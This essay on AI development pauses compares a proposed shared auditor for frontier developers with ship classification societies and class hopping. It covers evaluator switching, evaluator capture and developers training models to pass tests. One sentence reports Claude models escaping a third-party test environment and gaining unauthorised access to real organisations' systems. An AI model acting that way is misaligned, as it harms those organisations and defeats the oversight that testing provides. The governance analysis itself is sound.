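# Shared private evaluators, AI development pauses and the problem of class hopping

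## How ship classification works and why a pause needs a third party

In an AI development pause, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, agree to stop work on stronger ones. Most plans for a pause rely on governments to enforce it, but another idea relies on contracts. Each frontier developer would sign a contract with the same private evaluator, an outside body that tests models or inspects a developer's practices, and promise to stop work when the evaluator reports a dangerous result in any signatory's model. Could an evaluator make several competitors stop if its only power came from contracts?

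Merchant shipping has used a related arrangement for some 250 years. Private classification societies set technical rules for ships, inspect them and certify those that comply. A ship that loses its certificate can lose its insurance and its right to trade. Private inspection has sometimes failed, as when some owners switched societies to avoid repairs.

### Why one developer will not stop alone

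*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, describes how much of the work of building AI had already passed to AI systems. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The essay also sets out conditions for a credible pause in AI development. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need proof that the others had stopped, and they would have to settle "what triggers [the pause], what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

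Favaro and Clark grant that a single developer could stop tomorrow, but they think this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because it would mainly change who is in front. A slowdown that let the least cautious companies catch up could leave everyone less safe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes an earlier attempt at a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

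Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers face this dilemma if each ranks the possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst: it continues while the other pauses; both pause; both continue; it pauses while the other continues. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would prefer a joint pause.

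Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which implies that it prefers a joint pause to any other outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which A has no reason to continue once it has proof that B has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, A continues despite that proof unless somebody penalizes it for doing so. Favaro and Clark seem to have both cases in mind. They make the conditional promise, but they also call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". No developer can see a rival's true preferences, so a contract would have to provide for the prisoner's dilemma, with a penalty as well as proof.

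The proof is hard to get because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and their inputs have many other uses. Rivals are also badly placed to check on one another, because a developer would have to open its models and computing records to a competitor that might have commercial reasons for starting a pause or prolonging one. In theory, an outsider who works for all of them avoids both problems. The most direct version is a mutual auditor, an evaluator that contracts separately with several developers and can require all of them to pause.

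Since June the developers have sounded more willing to slow down. Employees of several labs published a letter in July, and Fortune's (2026) report on it noted that a slowdown would need to be verified and that every company would need to be held to the same rules at the same time. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but their proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation.

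Not everyone accepts the premise. Internet Governance Project (2026) treated Anthropic's essay as a repeat of the 2023 call for a pause, with arguments that only appeared more rational. OpenAI's objection bears more directly on private evaluators. In June, it said that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that private companies should not do so alone (quoted in Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). Shipping is a good place to examine that objection, because private inspectors do much of the inspecting for governments.

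### Who writes a society's rules and who pays it

Ship classification began in the second half of the eighteenth century, when marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London wanted an independent assessment of the ships that owners asked them to cover. A committee began to grade each ship every year. Those grades have mostly disappeared, and according to IACS's *Classification societies*, a ship is now either "in" or "out" of class, depending on whether it meets its classification society's rules.

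Seven leading societies formed the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968. It now has twelve members, whose rules cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, according to *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)*, a profile by REMPEC, the marine-pollution response centre for the Mediterranean. One member, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), had 312 million gross tons in class at the end of 2025 and describes itself as the largest society by that measure. More than fifty organisations worldwide say they offer some form of classification, most of them outside IACS, so an owner whom the leading societies turn away still has other options.

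Each society writes and publishes its own rules, which cover hull strength and the reliability of propulsion, steering and power generation, but generally not matters such as crew size and life-saving equipment. IACS members also agree on Unified Requirements, technical minimums that each society writes into its own rules and may exceed. A member that finds part of a requirement unsuitable can declare a reservation and give technical reasons. For the hulls of bulk carriers and double-hull oil tankers, the members adopted common rules that allow no reservations. Societies can therefore still compete on how strict they are, though mostly above a common minimum.

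The shipowner chooses the society and pays for its surveys, though the shipyard usually pays during construction. This arrangement is somewhat at odds with the societies' claim to independence. IACS's definition of a classification society excludes any body that is controlled by shipowners or shipbuilders or has interests in their businesses. It does not exclude bodies that depend on their fees, and a rule that did would leave IACS with no members.

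### From the first survey to withdrawal of class

A classed ship goes through a five-year cycle of surveys. Every year a surveyor makes a general examination of the hull and machinery, which takes a few hours to a few days. A more thorough intermediate survey takes place about halfway through the cycle. The cycle ends with a special survey to renew the class certificate, which can take several weeks. It normally includes an inspection out of the water, and surveyors also take ultrasonic measurements to find out how much steel has corroded away. The surveys become more rigorous as the ship ages.

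A surveyor inspects only a sample of the ship and may visit only once a year. Between visits, the society relies on the owner, who must report any damage or deterioration that could affect class. By issuing a class certificate, the society attests that the ship complies with its rules. IACS says the certificate is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness, because the society does not control how the owner and crew run the ship between surveys.

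If a surveyor finds a defect that threatens the ship's structure or watertightness, the owner must repair it promptly and thoroughly. For lesser damage, or a temporary repair that will do for a while, the surveyor can impose a condition of class, which is a repair, survey or other measure that the owner must complete by a set date for the ship to keep its class. The ship can keep trading until then. Some societies call this condition a "recommendation", although it is mandatory.

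If an owner misses a date, the consequence depends on what was due. The rules described here are from IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019), in the version that applied from July 2020. IACS revised the procedure again in November 2024, according to its *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025). An overdue periodic survey suspends class automatically. For example, a ship with an anniversary date of 15 April can have its annual survey from 16 January to 15 July. If the survey is not complete by then, and no surveyor is on board finishing it, the ship's class is suspended without any decision by the society. An overdue condition of class leaves more room for discretion. It starts a suspension procedure unless the society has agreed to postpone the date.

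The society may extend the deadline for a special survey by at most three months, and only in "exceptional circumstances", which the procedure defines as a lack of dry docks, repair facilities or essential materials, or delays from avoiding severe weather. A surveyor must first attend the ship, carry out an annual survey and re-examine any conditions of class. An owner doesn't gain time by being late, because the society dates the survey from the original deadline.

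Suspension is the temporary form of losing class. It ends when a surveyor completes the overdue survey or verifies that the owner has dealt with the overdue condition. After six months, the society must withdraw class, although it may wait longer if the ship is not trading. These rules settle privately, for one ship at a time, the three points that Anthropic wanted a pause agreement to cover. A missed date can trigger the suspension, a completed survey or repair lifts it, and the society adjudicates.

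A few ships hold class with two societies at once. If one society suspends such a ship's class for technical reasons, the procedure requires it to tell the other within five working days and explain why. The second society must then suspend class too, unless it can document that the first suspension is incorrect.

### Private class and public certificates

Class is a private status, but public law also requires a ship to have certificates. These are based on conventions that governments negotiate at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The conventions include the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and the convention on load lines, the marks that show how deeply a ship may be loaded. A ship's flag state, the country where its owner has registered it, is responsible for enforcing these statutory rules.

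Many flag states lack the staff or worldwide reach to inspect their own ships, so they authorise classification societies, known in this role as recognised organisations, to do it for them. A recognised organisation may survey a ship and issue the statutory certificate on the state's behalf. In most cases it may also demand repairs and withdraw the certificate if the owner does not make them. IACS members generally refuse statutory work on ships they do not class, apart from certificates for safety management and security. The same surveyor can therefore have authority both from a contract with the owner and from a government.

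The two kinds of certificate also depend on each other. SOLAS requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a recognised society, or national standards that give equivalent safety. When a society suspends or withdraws class, it notifies the flag state and publishes this on its website and in Equasis, a public database on ships. The flag state then generally invalidates the statutory certificates for construction and equipment. Much of the force of a society's refusal therefore comes from law, which matters for any proposal to copy the arrangement by contract alone.

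Commercial parties and other governments act on class as well:

- The hull insurer covers damage to the ship itself. Underwriters can ask a society to inform them when it suspends or withdraws a ship's class.
- The P&I club (short for protection and indemnity) is a mutual insurer that shipowners own together. It covers their liability to others, for instance after an oil spill.
- A port state is any country whose port the ship visits. Its officials may inspect a foreign ship and, if need be, detain it, which the trade calls port state control.
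- The charterer hires the ship. Oil companies set up their own checks on ships, known as vetting, and these draw on class records and outstanding conditions of class, as explained in IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies* (2024).
- The lender finances the ship and usually takes a mortgage over it. Loan agreements commonly oblige the owner to keep the ship in class, so that the security keeps its value.

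### Changing society

An owner may move a ship from one society to another, often for an ordinary reason such as a better price or a wish to keep a whole fleet with one society. The industry calls this a transfer of class, in which the ship leaves the "losing society" and joins the "gaining society". Class hopping is a transfer made to avoid repairs or stricter surveys. It is possible because owners can choose their society, and a gaining society has a reason to go along with it because it needs the fees. IACS has a common transfer procedure meant to prevent class hopping.

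An AI developer that hires its own evaluator could similarly avoid or shorten a pause by moving to another evaluator. This is called evaluator switching. The table shows this parallel and the others.

| In shipping | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ship | AI model |
| Shipowner | Frontier developer |
| Classification society | Evaluator |
| Class rules and surveys | Safety thresholds and tests of models |
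| Condition of class | A fix that the evaluator requires by a set date |
| Suspension of class | A pause in work on the model |
| Flag state | Government of the country where the developer is based |
| Port state | Government of another country where customers use the model |
| Insurers, lenders and charterers | Insurers, investors and business customers |
| Class hopping | Evaluator switching |

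## The 2023 proposal for one auditor with power to stop several developers

Alaga and Schuett (2023) made the first full proposal for a mutual auditor in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's open letter had asked for a single pause of fixed length, regardless of what current models could do. Alaga and Schuett wanted a pause to start only when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and to last until its developer had dealt with the danger. Schuett said in an interview with Marketplace, *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), that this could lead to many pauses, or to none if the models proved harmless.

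ARC Evals, a nonprofit evaluator now called METR, had already examined GPT-4 and two Claude models before their release and concluded that the versions it tested did not have the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. But nobody had settled what should happen if a model failed. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though there had been much less discussion of what its competitors should then do.

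### From a failed test to a restart

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing new biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
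5. Work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold.

An evaluator tests for a capability by trying to get the model to use it. Schuett told Marketplace that evaluators check whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources by breaking that task into smaller ones, such as creating a bitcoin wallet or solving a captcha, and seeing how well the model does on each. Schuett admitted that the result is somewhat subjective.

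When a classification society suspends a ship's class, the suspension affects only that ship. Under the 2023 proposal, a failure at one developer also stops its competitors, because similar models probably have similar capabilities and somebody else would otherwise build and release a dangerous model. One reader of the paper asked why training should stop, since a dangerous model that nobody deploys doesn't seem to pose a risk. Alaga and Schuett had already given some reasons: developers use models internally before release, outsiders can steal them, and scaling up a dangerous model probably makes it more dangerous.

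Testing has risks of its own. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

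### Four ways to make developers stop

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the developers to it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who tells the other developers | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Only whistleblowers and the public | Developers, by publishing their results | Each developer for itself |
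| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | The developer whose model failed | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, because it needs neither a contract nor a law, but Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version. Developers' promises since 2023 support that preference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether their policies commit them to halt development when safety measures fall short. Four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". In 2023, Alaga and Schuett had cited Anthropic's new safety policy, which included commitments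 to pause, as a model for others. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety policies, records that a later revision of Anthropic's policy removed the unilateral pause.

In a pausing agreement, the developers sign one contract with each other, agreeing to hire an outside tester and to pay a penalty if they break it. An independent arbitrator settles disputes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four developers founded in July 2023, could instead make pausing a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement. A direct promise between competitors to stop work is also the option most exposed to competition law.

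Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require developers to run tests and pause, partly because this is the only version in which a democratically legitimate body takes part in the decision. OpenAI made a similar point in June 2026. But legislation takes time, companies can lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may be reluctant to enforce it. Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was "close to the sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what developers might accept.

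### The contract, promise by promise

No developer has to sign anything with a competitor. The contracts with the auditor all contain the same five promises.

Each developer promises the auditor access to every frontier model it builds. The auditor writes and updates the tests, with input from the developers, and applies the same thresholds to everyone. But the auditor can only test the models it knows about, and a developer could show it one version and release another. According to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-4 it released differed from the one outsiders had audited. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions, or their answers to a secret set of questions. Neither check would help for long if the developer kept updating the model after release.

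Evaluators have better access now than they did in 2023. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, whose first assessment covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. They also don't give access to every frontier model.

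The developer promises to pause when one of its own models fails. This resembles an ordinary suspension of class, except that the developer must also stop work on similar models.

Each developer consents to the auditor telling the other developers when its model fails. Without this clause, the auditor's duty of confidentiality would probably prevent it from warning anyone. Developers have reasons to resist the clause. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review under earlier terms, though it made no redactions. A mutual auditor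 couldn't work under such a veto. The contract could limit the auditor's notice to the fact that a model had failed, but competitors would then have to stop expensive work on evidence they could not see. They also couldn't tell which of their own models were similar to the failed one, so the auditor would have to decide that for them.

Each developer promises to pause when another developer's model fails. Without this promise, the auditor would just audit several developers separately. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the promise could also make the separate contracts look like a joint restriction on output.

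Finally, each developer promises to resume only with the auditor's permission. If each could decide for itself, the others would probably want to restart before the one whose model had failed. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the safety threshold for a restart higher than the danger threshold for a pause, with harder and more varied tests. A ship's surveyor lifts a suspension after checking a known list of overdue surveys and repairs, but the auditor would need discretion, because it would have to judge whether the developer understood the capability well enough and had adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to be wary of giving one organisation that much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars in revenue.

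### What stops, and what the proposal leaves open

A pause would cover four kinds of activity:

- The developer stops current training runs and delays planned ones, including fine-tuning.
- It does not deploy the model that failed, or similar models.
- It restricts access to similar models that customers already use. A developer cannot take back a model whose weights anyone can download, so signatories would have to stop releasing their frontier models that way.
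- It stops publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether it should stop doing the research.

The 2023 proposal does not define which models are "similar", although it mentions architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. Under a broad definition, one failure would stop every frontier model that any signatory is building, while under a narrow one, a competitor that had used a slightly different training method could carry on. The scope of "related" research is also unclear.

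The proposal also does not specify the danger threshold. It has to be high, because a pause is so disruptive that it should be rare, but a high threshold lets more dangerous models through. Developers have since written thresholds into their own policies and found them hard to apply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers either announced that new models had set off early warnings or could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

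An independent evaluator may still leave it unclear whether a developer should pause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". If a pause had depended on that threshold, the auditor and the developer could have disagreed about whether "plausible" was enough to start one. A shipowner has much less room to dispute that an annual survey is overdue. A pause contract would have to say whether the auditor must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it isn't.

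### Breach and pay

If the auditor reports a failure and one developer keeps training, the auditor can sue. But in many countries, courts are more willing to award money for a broken contract than to order a party to keep its promise. As Alaga and Schuett acknowledge, a developer could therefore breach the contract and pay. If a pause would cost it $3 billion and the penalty is $500 million, continuing saves it $2.5 billion, minus the harm to its reputation. A developer that expects to gain a lasting lead might accept a much larger penalty.

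Under the 2023 proposal, the penalty would be large and tied to revenue. However, courts in the United States and England can refuse to enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the loss or interest it protects. Damages also normally compensate the party that received the promise, which here is the auditor, and the auditor loses very little when a developer keeps training. The competitors that stopped may lose a great deal, but they have no contract with the developer that didn't. The contracts could give those competitors a right to sue, but the scheme would then look more like the direct agreement between competitors that it was supposed to replace.

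One developer's breach also creates a problem for the developers that did stop. If their contracts still bind them, the most honest signatories fall behind, but if the breach releases them, a single defector can end the pause for everyone.

A classification society rarely has to sue an owner, because insurers, lenders and flag states act when it withdraws class. The closest equivalent in the 2023 proposal is a suggestion that cloud computing providers change their terms of service so they can restrict a developer's computing power during a pause. This would do little against a developer with its own data centres. Alaga and Schuett conclude that contracts would have to work alongside reputation and outside scrutiny, and that reliable enforcement would probably need legal powers.

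### One set of tests for everyone

A mutual auditor also spreads its mistakes. Take five developers whose models the auditor evaluates four times a year each, which makes 20 evaluations. Suppose that all the models are safe and that each evaluation has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

That pause would stop all five developers. A developer that paused only for its own failures would face a yearly chance of 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%, so joining the scheme roughly quadruples its risk of being paused. But the failures are probably not independent, because the same auditor runs the same tests. In the extreme case, where a faulty test always fails either all five developers in the same quarter or none of them, the yearly chance drops back to 8%.

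The auditor could require a second, independent test before it called a pause. With a 2% false-alarm rate on each test, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.04%, and the yearly chance of a needless pause falls below 1%. But a dangerous model would also have to fail both tests to trigger a pause. If each test misses 10% of dangerous models, the share missed rises from 10% to 19%.

The opposite risk is a blind spot that all the developers share. Alaga and Schuett count consistency as a benefit of the mutual auditor, because every developer faces the same tests and thresholds, but it also means that any gap in the tests affects every developer. Suppose five models have all acquired the same dangerous capability, any given set of tests has a 20% chance of missing it, and one detection is enough to stop everyone. If one auditor gives all five models the same tests, the chance of missing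 it in all of them is 20%. If five auditors use independent tests, the chance falls to 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. Real auditors borrow each other's methods, so five auditors would miss the capability more often than that, though probably less often than a single auditor would.

Developers could also train their models to pass a single set of tests, intentionally or not, which is why Alaga and Schuett recommend private test questions and some secrecy about methods. In 2023, Schuett told Marketplace that the lack of good evaluations was probably the main obstacle to the scheme, and that perhaps a handful of organisations could run them. The tests have since had to keep up with much stronger models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also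 getting harder to measure.

### Several auditors and the chance to switch

Alaga and Schuett also consider a variant in which developers hire different auditors, such as specialists or large accounting firms that subcontract the technical work. A failure reported by any auditor would still stop every developer. The developers would not have to agree on a single auditor, and different tests might find different dangers. The 2023 proposal gives the other auditors no right to contest a stop, unlike the similar IACS rule for ships classed with two societies, which lets the second society contest a suspension.

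Setting one danger threshold across tests that measure different things is hard, although a common standards body, an idea that returned in 2026, might help. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. It could do so by hiring the strictest auditor available and submitting a model that it expected to fail. A pause that stopped everyone equally would not narrow the gap, but the developer would gain if its smaller models did not count as similar, or if it used the time to build data centres that the leader already had. A developer in the lead might also trigger a pause dishonestly, to hold its competitors back. The proposed safeguards are whistleblowers and transparent evaluations, but transparency is hard to reconcile with the secrecy meant to stop developers from training for the test.

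A developer that leaves a mutual auditor also leaves the scheme, which everyone notices. If there are several auditors, it can switch to another and remain a member in good standing, perhaps with a shorter pause. The proposal has no rules on whether a pause still applies after a switch, who may then lift it, or what the old auditor must give the new one.

Auditors who depend on developers' fees have a reason to go easy on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls this evaluator capture and compares it to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers whose debt they rated. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* lists races to the bottom among the problems facing AI evaluation. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, prefer external audits to internal ones, but only if the audits follow credible standards,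 and they do not trust the industry to write those.

A critic who responded soon after the 2023 paper was published doubted that a single auditor would serve the whole industry. Auditing is profitable, the critic argued, so new firms will enter the market. Unless the law prevents it, a developer will look for an auditor that is respectable enough to satisfy outsiders but loose enough to let the developer's own view of its models influence the result. The auditors would then compete for clients by being lenient. They would also hesitate to order a pause, because a developer might sue them for lost profits. The critic would be reassured by examples of other industries in which one or two firms do most of the auditing, or by a practical set of rules that several auditors could share.

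So far, the critic has been right about the number of auditors. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture, a large consulting firm of roughly the kind the critic expected to enter the market. OpenAI has its four assessors. In December, six companies agreed with the White House to each hire an external auditor by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and do not require the companies to share an auditor.

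There is less evidence that the auditors are lenient. METR, which works for both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. But that disagreement did not stop any training, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would treat an auditor that could cost it billions.

The critic also overlooks a reason for developers to want a common auditor. A developer signs up mainly to make its competitors stop, so it wants a strict auditor for them, and it could refuse to sign unless they accept the same one. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to join only if their main competitors do. This incentive might be enough to get a single auditor started, but it would be weaker during a long pause, when each developer would prefer a softer auditor for itself. A scheme that starts with one auditor should therefore have rules for several. Shipping's classification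 societies have spent decades trying to write shared rules for owners who want to leave, although shipping doesn't give the critic an example of an industry with one or two inspectors.

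## Lloyd's Register and the insurers who rely on class

Ship classification began with a single evaluator. In the mid-eighteenth century, an underwriter had to check a ship's soundness himself or trust possibly misleading second-hand information, according to the University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. Underwriters also split large risks among themselves. If 20 of them each insured 5% of a ship, separate inspections would have cost 20 times as much as one and found much the same things.

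In 1760, customers of Lloyd's coffee house formed the Society for the Registry of Shipping to keep a shared record of ships. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Our history*, the Society hired retired sea captains to inspect ships at 16 British ports and published its first Register Book in 1764. Entries described each ship's timber, repairs and guns, and graded its hull and equipment. From 1775 the hull grade was a letter and the equipment grade a number, so the best ships were rated "A1". The Society later became Lloyd's Register, a classification society separate from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market that also began at the coffee house.

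The underwriters paid for the grades and controlled them. Subscriptions to the book funded the surveyors, according to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, and almost all of the 11 committee members were underwriters. Builders paid nothing for an entry, so the Society avoided the conflict of interest that critics see in AI evaluators who depend on developers' fees. But underwriters had their own interests, since a low grade could justify a higher premium. Subscribers who showed the book to an outsider also had to pay a fine, which protected the Society's income but made it harder for owners to learn their ships' grades.

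### The shipowners' rival register

In 1797 the Society changed its rules so that a ship built on the Thames could keep the top grade for 13 years, but an identical ship from another British port for only eight. Lloyd's Register Foundation calls this arbitrary discrimination, and it affected more than 40% of that year's new ships. The time limits also ignored maintenance. A ship that had dropped out of the top grade could never return to it, however well its owner looked after it, according to *Marine insurance now and in the future*, written in about 1989 by Nunn, a London underwriter. Owners had to replace sound ships to get the top grade back, and the chairman of the shipowners' society thought this was causing a glut of ships.

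The owners and their allies responded with their own register in 1799. People called it the Red Book and the underwriters' register the Green Book, after their covers. In 1800 the Red Book had 125 subscribers and the Green Book 233. A year later the Red Book listed more ships than the Green Book, although most ships appeared in both. The underwriters reversed some of their less controversial changes, and in 1810 they cut their price to match the Red Book's.

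This looks a lot like class hopping, because owners who disliked one evaluator's grades set up another. But they had a legitimate complaint, since the 1797 rules marked ships down for where they came from rather than for their condition.

The rivalry nearly bankrupted both registers. In 1829 the underwriters admitted that they had lost an average of £500 a year for 20 years. By 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and the Red Book had 75, a third fewer in total than in 1800. Shipowners were keeping the Red Book going with their own money.

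The University of Oxford case study concludes that competition made the grades less accurate. Subscribers suspected both registers of grading for political reasons, and critics complained that standards varied between ports and that nobody supervised the surveyors properly. But the evidence that competition caused these faults is thin. Inspectors had no clear standards before the split either, according to AIM25, an online guide to archives in London. Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues (2025), in *The Lloyd's Register Archive*, found that few administrative records survive from before 1834. They also found that only the Red Book printed yearly totals for each grade, so it is hard to tell which register was more lenient.

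The two registers merged in 1834. Merchants, underwriters and shipowners each received eight of the 24 seats on the new committee. Lloyd's Register required a new survey, not just the old grade, before it would give an existing ship a full entry, and from 1839 it removed any ship it had not surveyed since the merger, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* explains. It paid most of its port surveyors £150 to £200 a year, at least three times the wage of a skilled city worker. It barred them from investing in ships they inspected, and often moved them between ports to keep them from getting too close to local builders. From 1840 a committee of senior staff toured the ports to check their work.

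The 1834 register had 721 subscribers, three times as many as the two old books had together in 1833. Restored trust may explain part of the increase, but the price had also fallen, from the ten guineas a year that the Green Book charged in 1829 to three.

Without a strong rival, Lloyd's Register was slow to accept new materials. Liverpool underwriters started a register for iron ships in 1862, and a year later Lloyd's Register refused to class a steel ship because its surveyors thought the metal was brittle. Lloyd's Register began classing steel hulls in 1867 and absorbed the Liverpool register in 1885. A mutual auditor for AI could face a similar rival if its tests fell behind the models.

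Shipowners now pay for surveys, and insurers rely on the results without being party to the contract. The American Bureau of Shipping's standard contract expressly denies insurers any rights under it (Okere 2007, *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective*).

### What happens to a ship's insurance when it loses class

Insurers could inspect ships themselves, but they would learn less than a classification society does. A surveyor who examines a ship once, before a new policy, has little time and doesn't know its history, whereas a society may have followed the ship since its design. The owner also loses income for every day that an inspection keeps the ship out of service. Insurers therefore write class requirements into their policies.

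The table compares four sets of terms. Cefor's *Clause 4* reproduces the rule from the Institute Time Clauses (Hulls) of 1983, a standard London policy that mainly covers damage to the ship. It also describes the Nordic Plan, which shipowners and insurers in the Nordic countries negotiate together. The cargo terms are from the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Classification Clause* (2001). The P&I terms, for an owner's liability to others, are from *Termination and cesser* and *Conditions of cover*, both by the Norwegian marine insurer Gard.

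| Insurance | If the ship loses class | If the ship changes society | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, London clauses (1983) | Ends automatically, or at the next port if the ship is at sea | Ends in the same way | Underwriters agree otherwise in writing |
| Hull, Nordic Plan | Ends automatically, or at the nearest safe port if the ship is at sea | Continues, but the insurer may cancel on 14 days' notice | Insurer explicitly agrees to continue |
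| Cargo (2001) | Agreed rates no longer apply, and the cargo owner must notify underwriters | No effect if the new society belongs to IACS | Ships in purely coastal trade may use a national society |
| P&I, Gard | Ends immediately | Continues if Gard approves the new society | Gard decides to continue or restore cover |

Suspension of class has the same effect as withdrawal under hull policies and under Gard's rules. Suppose a ship's annual survey is due by 15 July, but the ship is at sea and doesn't reach port until 24 July. Its P&I cover stops as soon as the society suspends class, but its hull cover under the 1983 clauses lasts until it arrives. For more than a week, the ship is insured against damage to itself and for up to three quarters of its liability for collisions with other ships, but not for liabilities such as pollution or injuries to people. Neither insurer has to make a decision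 or send a notice. Class returns when the owner completes the survey, but the owner needs the insurers' agreement to restore the cover.

The 1983 clauses are more lenient if the ship lost class because of damage that the policy covers. In that case, hull cover ends only if the ship leaves its next port without the society's approval. Without this exception, a careful owner could lose both class and all further insurance because of a storm.

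An overdue condition of class can also be expensive, even if the society takes no action. Gard keeps the ship insured but can refuse any claim that arises while the repair is overdue, even if the repair has nothing to do with the accident.

English courts have enforced terms of this kind. In *Pindos Shipping v Raven* (1983), a ship sank in a storm while it was out of class. Its policy contained the words "warranted class maintained". The owner argued that it had never meant to include that condition, but the court found for the underwriters.

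The London market tightened its hull clauses in 1995. Owners now had to use a society that the underwriters accepted and comply on time with its requirements for keeping the ship seaworthy. Unless the society had granted an extension, an overdue periodic survey could end the insurance even if the society had not suspended class. The International Hull Clauses of 2003 kept the duties to use an accepted society and to comply with its requirements on time.

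The policies differ most over class hopping. Under the 1983 clauses, any change of society ends hull cover unless the underwriters agree, even if the new society is as strict as the old one. This gives insurers a chance to ask why the owner is moving. The wording of the 1983 clause contradicts a claim, which Okere repeats from another writer, that owners could change societies freely during a policy until 1995. Under the Nordic Plan, an insurer that objects to the change has to act. To reject a claim, it must also prove that it would not have accepted the risk if it had known about the change, as Gard's *Brief overview of the Nordic Plan and Institute Time Clauses (Hulls) (ITCH)* (2012) explains.

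Gard's P&I rules deal with unfinished repairs more directly, requiring an owner who changes society to tell the club immediately and disclose every outstanding requirement from any society that has classed the ship. Gard says owners commonly move because they disagree with their society about repairs and may want a less strict one. The rules also allow the club to check the owner's disclosure against records from the ship's current and former societies.

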